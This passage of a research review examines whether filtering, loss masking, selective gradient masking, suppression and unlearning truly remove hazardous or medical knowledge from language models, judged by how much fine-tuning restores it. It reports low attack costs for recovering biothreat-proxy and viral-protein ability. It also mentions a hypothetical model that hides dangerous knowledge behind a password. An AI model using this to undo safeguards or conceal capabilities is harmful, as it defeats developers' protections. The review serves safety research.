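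*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* contains a second hint. The researchers told the model that it was in "quarantine mode", using the ordinary English word instead of the marker. Under this instruction, the model gave risky advice 0% of the time before the risky-advice fine-tuning and 51% of the time after those 60 steps. The same fine-tuning could also make it answer in German or Shakespearean English, and the researchers point out that the model probably knew these styles from pretraining, so training may only have had to select them. Toxic style may be similar, since a model learns most of the words and grammar of an insult from harmless text. But none of the harmful text in this experiment was masked, and the model was about 65 times larger than Rathi and Radford's largest, so we can't compare its 60 steps with their recovery times.

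Toxic writing also contains knowledge, which could slow part of the recovery. Online forums have coded insults and slang names for the groups they attack. A classifier that recognises these words will flag them nearly everywhere, so a masked model never learns to write them, just as it never learns to write the name of a rare disease. We might therefore expect fine-tuning to restore plain rudeness within a few steps after any of the treatments, and a forum's private vocabulary more slowly. Having seen the masked comments as context would mainly help with that vocabulary.

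Medical recovery may likewise be partly recovery of style. PubMed articles have a standard layout and a formal tone, so a model can lower its loss on them by learning to write "the patients were randomly assigned" before it knows any medicine. Rathi and Radford removed the non-medical tokens from their medical test articles, which should keep most of this effect out of the loss. Recording the loss on the removed tokens as well could show whether the style of a medical article returns before its content.

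## Recovery in models trained on filtered data

We can only interpret a masked model's recovery time by comparing it with those of a model that never saw the harmful text in training and a model that learned the text normally and then went through unlearning. Rathi and Radford measured all three for medicine, and their masked model took longer to recover than the RMU and document-filtered models but less time than the one trained with token removal. Four other studies, one on medicine and three on other subjects, measured recovery after filtering, and three of the four also measured it after unlearning. None trained a model with context-only exposure, but they show how long recovery takes when a model has read little or nothing of the forget domain, and how much that time depends on the experiment.

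### Biology papers

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. They wanted the models to lack "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning facts that are fairly harmless but close to what someone would need to make a biological weapon. They measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test.

Their filter has two stages. A program first searches every document for words from a list, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 papers on the relevant subjects. Documents with fewer than two listed words go straight into the training data. A small classifier then checks the rest and keeps those it classifies as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute. For the most strictly filtered model, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more listed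 words, about 8.4% of the main pretraining data and 9.4% of the data for a shorter final stage.

The most strictly filtered model scored 35% on a version of the test without the questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone, compared with 43% for the unfiltered baseline and 25% for guessing. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered model scored 24% and the baseline 36%. Filtering hardly changed general knowledge. The baseline also scored low, so a filtered model had only about 8 to 12 points to regain.

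O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining. Circuit breaking trains a small set of extra weights to push the model's activations on harmful text in directions unrelated to the original ones. Before any attack, it worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions. They then fine-tuned all the models on papers of the kind they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the models with safeguards added after pretraining.

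O'Brien and colleagues claim only that their filtered models resisted an attack of 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, not that the models had caught up with unfiltered ones by then. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe those 305 million tokens as the amount needed to recover the lost performance. They estimate that one such run costs about $50 in rented hardware, if the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms and expect the text to be harder to get than the computing. The WMDP data sets and tests, which cover other subjects besides biology, cost over $200,000 to make.

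**Fine-tuning on harmless text.** The researchers also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text. The models with circuit breaking quickly regained their biothreat knowledge, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. Wikipedia text is unlikely to teach a model the answers to these questions, so the knowledge that came back must have been in the weights already. Harmless fine-tuning is therefore a cleaner test for latent capability than recovery fine-tuning, which also teaches the subject. Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning on exam questions was similar, but their models were too small for the result to show much.

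**Text supplied in the prompt.** O'Brien and colleagues also used a language model to help write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract. Models with circuit breaking mostly failed even then, so the researchers recommend combining filtering with circuit breaking. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

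A masked model would probably be at least as good as a filtered one at using a passage supplied in its prompt, because it was trained to predict what follows such text. In the email experiment by Kosireddy and Lucas, masked training made a model slightly more likely to respond to a phrase in its prompt. Nobody appears to have tested this with dangerous or medical text.

**False biology.** O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen the filter by adding papers that a language model had rewritten to contain false biology. These papers often raised the filtered models' scores on the biothreat test. The researchers suspect that reading text in the style of biology made the models better at guessing the right option. If so, a model can gain on such a test from text that contains none of the answers. A masked model might gain in the same way, and its score would then overstate what it knows. But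 the models in this experiment were trained to write the false papers as well as read them.

**Harmful style.** O'Brien and colleagues also attacked models that Maini and colleagues (2025) had trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful content. These models weren't consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request, which a model can show without specific knowledge. This fits the expectation that toxic style returns quickly after any of the four treatments. Filtering may offer little protection against toxic style, so even a large recovery gap between masked and filtered models in medicine would be weak evidence about toxic text.

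### Weights that the developer can delete

A filter only works on the text it catches. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) keep the harmful text in training but confine what the model learns from it to a few weights, which they delete afterwards. Their method, selective gradient masking, blocks something different from loss masking, despite the similar name.

Let $\theta_f$ be the weights set aside for the forget domain and $\theta_r$ all the others. With a learning rate of $\eta$ and simple gradient descent, the two methods update the model on a flagged document as follows:

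$$\text{loss masking:}\quad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_i (1-m_i)\,\nabla_{\theta}\,\ell_i$$

$$\text{selective gradient masking:}\quad \theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \eta \sum_i \nabla_{\theta_f}\,\ell_i, \qquad \theta_r \leftarrow \theta_r$$

Loss masking drops some tokens from the loss but lets the remaining tokens change every weight. Selective gradient masking counts every token but lets harmful documents change only the weights $\theta_f$. The model therefore learns to write the harmful text, and the developer removes that ability after training by setting $\theta_f$ to zero. When training on documents known to be harmless, the developer switches $\theta_f$ off so that the rest of the model learns to work without it. Documents with uncertain labels train all the weights.

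The difference between loss masking and selective gradient masking matters most for what a model learns from context. Loss masking leaves whatever the model learned from reading flagged words in all its weights. With selective gradient masking, removing $\theta_f$ removes most of that learning, because flagged documents update only those weights.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget domain. In each layer, they set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. They compared this model with two trained on filtered data. The weak filter dropped the biology articles, and the strict filter also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched that of a baseline trained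 on unfiltered data.

The baseline treated with RMU needed 13 million tokens of biology to recover. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and the strictly filtered model and the one with deleted weights needed 92 million each. Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, or about 137 million tokens, so the filtered models had to read about two-thirds as much biology as the data set contained. That's close to learning the subject from scratch, as we would expect if the filter had removed nearly all of it.

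The recovery curves also differ in shape. RMU's effect was gone after 50 steps. The model with deleted weights kept a higher loss on biology than the strictly filtered model for the first 150 steps, and both reached parity at step 350. But deleting weights had also made the model slightly worse in general, which could slow its learning. To check this, the researchers attacked filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when they matched the model with deleted weights on general topics. In this comparison, the model with deleted weights recovered about as fast as the weakly filtered one. Its loss fell faster at first, which suggests that part of its ignorance was superficial.

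**Mislabelled text.** The method's main advantage appears when a classifier misses harmful text. To test this under controlled conditions, the researchers trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain, and left part of the Spanish unlabelled. They measured leakage, which compares what the model learned from the unlabelled Spanish with what an ordinary model would learn from it:

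$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to do equally well}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in training}}.$$

With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, a 64-million-parameter model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7% as many, so its leakage was 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models. A filter has a leakage of 100% by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

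The likely reason is that the labelled Spanish soon makes the dedicated weights good at Spanish, so the model uses them for any Spanish text. Unlabelled Spanish then mostly changes those weights too. When the researchers measured a trained model's gradients without masking, Spanish text changed the dedicated weights far more than the others. With loss masking, by contrast, a Spanish word left unlabelled trains all the weights.

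Dangerous biology may be harder to separate from ordinary biology than Spanish is from English, though. On Wikipedia, where the labels had natural errors, selective gradient masking still gave a better trade-off than either filter, but by less than on the stories. It was also less efficient than filtering. On general topics, the final model was only as good as an ordinary model trained with 5% less compute, whereas filtering made the models better at those topics because they trained on more of the remaining text. Before the deletion, the model had learned biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute, which would make that version less useful to a developer who wanted to keep it for trusted users. A looser variant of the method reduced the gap to 30%.

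### Training against medical text

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) use the text that a filter has removed to make the model worse at the filtered subject. They repeated much of Rathi and Radford's medical experiment, including the attack with PubMed articles. They first dropped the most medical documents, which made up 20% of all tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the dropped documents to raise the loss. They call the use of gradient ascent during pretraining "suppression".

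The derivative of the loss with respect to the next word's score shows how suppression differs from the other ways of treating a flagged word. If the model gives that word a probability of $p$, the derivatives are:

| Treatment | Derivative | At $p = 0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | $p - 1$ | −0.9999 (strong push up) |
| Loss masking | $0$ | No push |
| Unlikelihood loss | $p$ | 0.0001 (almost no push) |
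| Gradient ascent | $1 - p$ | 0.9999 (strong push down) |

The unlikelihood loss that Wang and colleagues tried on toxic text has little further effect once the model gives a word a low probability. Gradient ascent lowers the probability most forcefully at that point and never stops, which is why it tends to ruin a model when developers apply it after pretraining. During pretraining, the 50 ordinary steps between ascent steps seem to repair most of the damage outside medicine. Glarou and Jaggi also tried a version of gradient ascent that stops once a word is no more likely than a random one, but found that plain gradient ascent gave a better balance between resistance and general ability.

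They counted the millions of PubMed tokens that each model needed to match the unfiltered baseline's loss on PubMed articles:

| Model size | Document filtering | Token removal | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

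At the largest size, recovery took about 20 times as many tokens with suppression as with filtering alone. The researchers used gentler suppression and a broader token filter at that size, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. They pretrained each model once and repeated only the fine-tuning.

All these amounts are small. The filtered model of a billion parameters recovered after 100,000 tokens, and the suppressed one after about 2 million, or 0.01% of its pretraining text. After the attack continued to 0.08% of pretraining, the suppressed model was still worse than the filtered one on medical questions but no longer worse than the model trained with token removal. Much of the twentyfold advantage is therefore a delay in recovery at the start of the attack.

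Suppression did little harm to general knowledge. For the largest model, the loss on general web text was 0.01 higher than the unfiltered baseline's, and the loss on correct answers to general exam questions was 0.16 higher, compared with 0.03 after filtering alone. The effect was larger for biology, the subject closest to medicine, where the loss on correct answers was 0.59 higher than the baseline's, compared with 0.44 after filtering and 1.01 after token removal. The extra training steps added about 2% to the compute.

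A side experiment by Glarou and Jaggi also found a high starting loss followed by a fast recovery. The optimizer keeps running averages of past gradients, and they normally kept separate averages for ordinary training and suppression. When they used the same averages for both in a model of 224 million parameters, its medical loss rose by 25 instead of 8, and its biology loss by 54 instead of 2. Yet it needed only 2.5 times as many tokens as the filtered model to recover, instead of 3.4 times, because most of the extra loss disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning. A masked model's high loss on medical text could likewise include a part that disappears quickly.

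The token-removal column is the closest these studies come to masking, and its results differ from Rathi and Radford's. Rathi and Radford's removal model withstood about nine times as much fine-tuning as their document-filtered one, while Glarou and Jaggi found a ratio of about two at a billion parameters and less in smaller models. The two teams used different classifiers, and Rathi and Radford's largest model was almost twice as big, but we can't tell which difference matters. If the advantage of removal over filtering can shrink this much between experiments, so can the advantage of masking, which was only twofold.

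RMU is an equally unreliable baseline. Rathi and Radford's document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens to recover as their RMU model, while the weakly filtered Wikipedia model needed 6.5 times as many. Most of Wikipedia's biology is in biology articles, so a document filter can remove it cleanly, whereas the medicine in web pages is scattered. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, RMU did better than filtering because they applied it to a model they had already filtered. A claim that a masked model resists recovery three times as long as an unlearned one therefore depends heavily on how the researchers did the unlearning.

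### Viral proteins

Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which read a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and learn by predicting hidden letters. This is called masked language modelling, and it differs from loss masking because only the hidden letters count in the loss, whereas loss masking excludes the masked tokens from it.

The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on about 315 billion tokens each. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the sequences, and their narrowest removed only proteins from families of viruses that infect humans, 0.1% of the sequences. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, especially the larger models, but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The researchers compared narrower filters at 650 million parameters, and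 those models did worse mainly on the virus families that the filter had removed, even though related viruses stayed in the data.

Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored nearly all the lost performance. The 3-billion-parameter model caught up with the unfiltered one after 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens, or 0.25% to 0.42% of its pretraining. The researchers estimated the cost at $47 to $79, not counting the work of finding suitable sequences. The 650-million-parameter model became slightly worse at other proteins as it recovered, but the loss was small compared with the gain.

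In Maiwald and colleagues' experiment, larger models needed a larger share of their pretraining to recover, about 0.1% at 150 million parameters and 0.3% at 650 million. Rathi and Radford found the opposite trend in text models. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens. The larger models did learn faster per step, but filtering had also left them further behind. Unlike Rathi and Radford, Maiwald and colleagues also didn't give larger models more text. Glarou and Jaggi did increase the text with model size, and their larger filtered models needed a smaller share of pretraining to recover.

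### Which recovery costs we can compare

| Domain and model size | Treatment | What the model had to match | Forget-domain tokens | Share of pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat proxy papers, 6.9 billion | Document filtering | No parity point given | 305 million (length of attack) | 0.06% |
| Wikipedia biology, 254 million | RMU | Baseline's loss on biology articles | 13 million | 0.35% |
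| | Weak filter | Same | 85 million | 2.3% |
| | Strict filter | Same | 92 million | 2.5% |
| | Selective gradient masking | Same | 92 million | 2.5% |
| Medicine, 1.03 billion | Document filtering | Baseline's loss on PubMed articles | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| | Filtering, then RMU | Same | 0.15 million | 0.0007% |
| | Token removal | Same | 0.23 million | 0.001% |
| | Filtering with suppression | Same | 2.09 million | 0.01% |
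| Viral proteins, 3 billion | Filtering out all viral proteins and relatives | Baseline's loss on viral proteins | 800 to 1,300 million | 0.25% to 0.42% |

We can compare treatments within one domain because its models had the same baseline, test text and attack. Comparing across domains makes little sense. The filtered Wikipedia models needed almost a thousand times as many tokens as the medical ones, though both are small text models.

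The difference probably comes mostly from the baselines. The unfiltered Wikipedia model had trained on over a hundred million tokens of the same kind of article used in the test, so its loss was hard to match. The unfiltered medical model had learned medicine from web pages and hadn't adapted to research papers, so a filtered model could match its loss on PubMed partly by learning how such papers are written. The attacks also differed, since Glarou and Jaggi gave each model the learning rate that restored it fastest, while Shilov and colleagues describe a single setting. The protein figures are even less comparable, because a token there is one amino acid.

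We also can't apply Rathi and Radford's ratios to the other studies. Their masked model needed about twice as many tokens as their document-filtered one. If the same held on Wikipedia, a masked model would need about 170 million tokens of biology, more than the data set contains. To find out where masking ranks in one of these groups, researchers would have to train a masked model alongside the others. Glarou and Jaggi's setup would be the easiest to extend. The loss on flagged tokens is already zero in their token-removal models, so a masked version would only need to keep the original words in the input.

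## What recovery speed can and cannot show

At 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford's masked model caught up with the unfiltered baseline on medical text after less than a quarter of the fine-tuning that the model trained with token removal needed. It takes four steps to get from this result to the conclusion that masked training stores medical knowledge:

1. Two models get the same fine-tuning, and the masked one reaches the target first.
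2. The masked model therefore had less left to learn.
3. Whatever it didn't have to learn was already in its weights.
4. It had learned this by reading the flagged words as context.

The masked model might instead learn faster even though it has just as much to learn. It might have started with something other than medical knowledge, such as a better grasp of how research papers read. Or it might have learned its medicine in the ordinary way, from words the classifier missed.

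### Bringing out old knowledge and teaching new

Fine-tuning can bring out what a model already knows and teach it what it doesn't. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) call these elicitation and teaching. They point out that a model with a latent capability and a model without it can have the same score before fine-tuning.

Elicitation can be quick because the model may only need to learn what kind of answer the user wants. "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4" or for "a simple addition problem", and one example is enough to show which. Teaching, by contrast, has to cover the subject itself. If a subject consists of 1,000 unrelated facts and each passage covers one at random, a learner needs about 7,500 passages on average to see them all.

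Donoway and colleagues propose a measure of how much a model absorbs during fine-tuning. It adds up how far the loss on each new example lies above the final model's loss on unseen text:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\ell_i - L_{\text{final}}\big),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ just before the model trains on it. Suppose, as an invented example, that one model's loss over five batches is 4.0, 2.3, 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0, and another's is 4.0, 3.5, 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0. If the target is 2.0, both models reach parity at the same moment. But the first has a total of 2.6 and the second 5.0, so the first had to absorb only about half as much. Researchers could compute this total from the logs of a recovery run, whereas the parity point ignores the shape of the curve.

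The shape of the curve alone isn't conclusive either. Donoway and colleagues show that learning the format of an answer also produces a steep early drop, and they recommend scoring only the words that give the answer. The total also depends on the optimiser and the learning rate.

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned models on PubMed articles and measured the loss on other PubMed articles. This test can't separate latent knowledge from new learning, because fine-tuning on ten articles about asthma should help a model predict an eleventh whether or not it had already learned about asthma.

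### Training on some facts and testing on others

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) introduces a test that separates the two. Deeb and Roger collect facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of major 20th-century events. Knowing that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 doesn't help anyone date a particular battle. After unlearning all the facts, they fine-tune the model on four-fifths of them and test it on the rest. The fine-tuning gets the model to try to answer such questions again but doesn't supply the test answers, so any it gets right beyond lucky guesses must come from information still in its weights.

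They tried this on Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, using 628 questions for fine-tuning and 157 for testing. They scored each unlearning method by its recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on the test facts after fine-tuning}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on them after the same fine-tuning}}.$$

For facts that the model had learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for all three methods tested, including RMU, so the methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them. Because the questions have four options, a model that knows nothing would still get about 25% right by guessing. If the original model gets 90% right, that is a rate of 28%, which is the right comparison rather than zero.

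The design depends on the facts being independent, so Deeb and Roger checked this with a list of invented people and their birthdays. They took a model that had never seen the list, fine-tuned it on part of the list, and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy was at most 31.2%, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing.

They also built a case closer to a masked model. They taught a model the invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of them by training only the second half. Its accuracy on the suppressed birthdays dropped to 35%. Fine-tuning on some of these birthdays raised its accuracy on the others to 83% by restoring access to facts still stored in the lower layers. A masked model may also hold knowledge in its lower layers that doesn't show in its output, although nobody has suppressed anything in it.

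**A version for masked models.** Researchers could write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each about the effect of a different drug. They would fine-tune every model on 800 of them and test it on the other 200. The model answers with a letter, so it never has to write a masked word. The numbers in this table are invented to show what the possible results would look like:

| Model | Fine-tuning questions, before and after | Test questions, before and after |
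|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 80% → 95% | 80% → 85% |
| Token removal | 25% → 90% | 25% → 28% |
| Masked, if the knowledge is latent | 25% → 92% | 25% → 70% |
| Masked, if the knowledge is missing | 25% → 92% | 25% → 30% |

The two masked models look the same before fine-tuning, and they learn the fine-tuning questions equally well. Their loss on medical articles could also fall at the same speed. Only the test questions tell them apart. The share of the baseline's knowledge that the masked model got from reading the flagged words is

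$$\frac{V_{\text{masked}} - V_{\text{removal}}}{V_{\text{unfiltered}} - V_{\text{removal}}},$$

where $V$ is the accuracy on the test questions after fine-tuning. It is 74% in the latent case and 4% in the other. With 200 test questions, each score has a margin of error of about six points, so a result of 4% would be indistinguishable from zero.

A high score would be strong evidence that masked training stores medical knowledge, but a low score would be weaker evidence that it doesn't. Deeb and Roger concede that if a model stores each fact in a different place, fine-tuning on some facts may not bring out the others. This could easily happen in a model trained with masking, which may need to learn a separate link from each drug to its effect.

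The test also has practical problems. Drugs that treat the same condition often have names with similar endings, so the fine-tuning questions could teach a model to guess from the endings. The removal model's score shows how much this helps. The unfiltered baseline also has to know the answers, but Rathi and Radford's largest baseline did poorly on medical exams, so the test may need a larger model or easier questions. Multiple-choice scores can also mislead. The forum post *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports that only 40–47% of the answers that unlearned models recovered on a hazardous-knowledge test looked genuine. In the rest, the model's reasoning contradicted itself or its text broke down.

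The invented birthdays behaved differently from the facts that Llama had learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger had to fine-tune the birthdays into the model before they could unlearn them. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but it was below 35% for the other two methods, which is close to chance. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, an account of the work for a general audience, Roger adds that the first version of the list gave some names more than one birthday, and that the unlearned birthdays had seemed recoverable until they corrected the list.

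*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) tested eight unlearning methods on models that take images as well as text, and likewise found that models forget fine-tuned knowledge faster than pretrained knowledge. Wang and colleagues' experiments on masked author names and Kosireddy and Lucas's on masked emails both used fine-tuning, so their results may not hold for masking throughout pretraining.

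**Style.** The design works for facts, but Deeb and Roger say it doesn't cover capabilities such as coding, because they are hard to split into independent parts. Roger is more optimistic in his post, since writing Python, for example, depends on knowing its syntax, which a developer could remove much like a fact. Plain rudeness has no such parts. Fine-tuning on any set of insults teaches a model to write others, so improvement on held-out insults would be little evidence of what it had stored. A forum's coded insults are more like facts, so researchers could teach a masked model the meanings of half of them and test it on the other half.

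### What else affects the speed

A model can learn a task quickly because it already knows related things. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, fine-tuned a small pretrained language model to tell world news from business news. It reached their target after about 75 steps, although they had not trained it on the task before. The same network with random weights had not reached it after 1,000 steps. The pretrained model's head start came from its general knowledge of language.

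The measured difference in recovery speed also depends on the target, which is the unfiltered baseline's loss. Suppose that a masked model's loss falls to 2.6 after 300 steps of fine-tuning and to 2.4 after 900, and that a removal model needs 1,000 and 1,800 steps. The masked model recovers 3.3 times as fast if the baseline's loss is 2.6, but only twice as fast if it is 2.4. A better baseline could therefore shrink the ratio without any change in what the masked model has learned.

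The learning rate also affects the result. Deeb and Roger tested a model that other researchers had treated with RepNoise, a method that scrambles a model's representations of harmful text to make the model hard to fine-tune. After trying many learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the advantage of token removal over document filtering was greatest in the largest model. The gap between removal and masking could also depend on model size.

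### Slow recovery doesn't prove absence

In several experiments, models that had learned a subject and then unlearned it took longer to recover than models that had never learned it. Recovery time therefore does not measure only how much knowledge a model lacks.

*UNO* (2025) tested this on models that generate images. The researchers trained models on handwritten digits or celebrity faces, made them unlearn one category, and then fine-tuned them on 20 examples of it for 50 steps. They compared the results with those of a model retrained from scratch without that category. Every unlearned model produced less of the forgotten category than the retrained model on digits, and more on faces. Judged by recovery alone, the digit models would seem to contain less information about the category than a model that had never seen it. The researchers ran the fine-tuning attack only once.

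Rosati and colleagues saw the same pattern in their news experiment. They taught a copy of the pretrained model to tell world news from business news, then trained the ability away. Although it had learned the task before, this copy needed about 252 steps to relearn it, more than three times as many as the model that had never been taught it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the unlearned copy was still 96% accurate on the other news categories, while the untaught model was only 34% accurate.

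With Glarou and Jaggi's suppression method, recovery speed also depended on when suppression started. Models took more fine-tuning to recover when it started after 60% of pretraining instead of at the beginning, although the number of suppression steps was the same. The late-start models had spent longer without suppression, learning whatever medicine the filter had let through.

In Rathi and Radford's test, the masked model's slower recovery is therefore poor evidence that it had learned less medicine than the document-filtered one. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that researchers should judge unlearning by comparing a model's internal representations and outputs with those of a model retrained without the data. For masking, the closest equivalent is the token-removal model, and nobody appears to have compared its representations with a masked model's in detail.

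### Information in the weights and recovery time

Rosati and colleagues make a more general objection. They prove that, contrary to what many researchers assume, an attacker won't necessarily need a lot of fine-tuning to teach a model the harmful ability, even if its weights contain no information about the harmful data. Information here means mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

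One of the paper's examples has a single weight, $a$. The input $x$ is either +1 or −1, the right answer is the same number, and the model outputs $ax$. With $a = 0$ the output is always 0, so it carries no information about the right answer. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$, and its gradient at $a = 0$ is −1. One training step with a step size of 1 raises $a$ to 1, which makes the model right every time. The input already contained everything the model needed, and one step was enough for the model to use it.

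Many different settings of a network's weights also produce exactly the same outputs. These settings hold the same information about the data, but fine-tuning can move faster from one than from another. Rosati and colleagues applied this to two of O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models, the unfiltered baseline and the most strictly filtered one. They rewrote each model's weights without changing its outputs, which required no further training or data. They then fine-tuned the models for 293 steps on 1,173 questions from the biology test, holding out 100 questions, and repeated each run three times.

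| Model | Typical steps to 60% accuracy on the fine-tuning questions | Final accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 125 | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original weights | 150 | 45.3% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten weights | 225 | 42.7% |
| Filtered, rewritten weights | 125 | 54.0% |

The unfiltered model with rewritten weights was trained on all the biology text that the filter removed, but it learned more slowly than the filtered model and did no better on held-out questions. The filtered model with rewritten weights learned the fine-tuning questions as fast as the unfiltered baseline. Much of the filtered model's apparent resistance could therefore come from how its weights happened to be arranged.

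Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues found is "simply" an artefact of this kind, which goes further than their experiment supports. On the 100 held-out questions, the rewritten filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered one, although with so few questions the gap could be chance. Rosati and colleagues used one learning rate for every model, whereas a competent attacker would tune it for each. Their attack was also much shorter than O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000 steps on biology papers. O'Brien and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on Wikipedia didn't raise the filtered models' scores, and that evidence doesn't depend on comparing speeds. They don't appear to have published a reply. Rosati and colleagues describe their result as a limit on guarantees, not on the usefulness of filtering.

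The same problem affects the independent-facts test. Rewriting the unfiltered model's weights cut its held-out accuracy from 60.0% to 42.7% without removing any of its knowledge. A model that is hard to fine-tune can therefore score low on held-out facts even if it contains the knowledge. Roger's post describes an extreme case in which developers can make models that strongly resist fine-tuning. Such a model could retain dangerous knowledge that only a password unlocks, and the test would wrongly indicate that the knowledge was gone. Roger doubts that anyone will achieve such resistance against an attacker with full access and reasonable resources.

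### What a sound test needs

Comparisons between similar models hold up best against these objections. Rathi and Radford's masked and removal models had the same architecture and training documents, and had to match the same baseline on the same medical articles. Differences in the baseline or the test therefore can't explain the 4.3-fold gap between them, but missed labels, the unfamiliar hidden token or a difference in how easily the two models learn still could. Absolute figures, such as the number of tokens or dollars an attacker needs, depend on which baseline and test are used.

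A sound test of context-only exposure would have these controls:

- The same starting weights, documents and document order for every model, with several repeats. In another experiment by Rosati and colleagues, models tended to recover faster when the same block of training text came later in the run.
- A masked model, a model trained with token removal, an unfiltered baseline and a document-filtered model, at several sizes.
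- Planted facts whose labels are certain. Researchers could write about invented drugs throughout the pretraining text and mask every sentence that states what a drug does, which would rule out learning from missed labels.
- Independent facts, with some for fine-tuning and others for testing. The researchers should also read the models' answers.
- Similar starting points. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) points out that gains in accuracy are hard to compare when models start from different scores. The researchers saved each model at many stages of unlearning, attacked every version, and compared versions that had started from nearly the same accuracy.
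- An attack tuned separately for each model, over learning rates, optimisers and equivalent forms of the weights. The fastest recovery is the one that counts.
- A separate round of fine-tuning on unrelated text, like O'Brien and colleagues' test with Wikipedia.
- Several parity targets and the whole loss curve.
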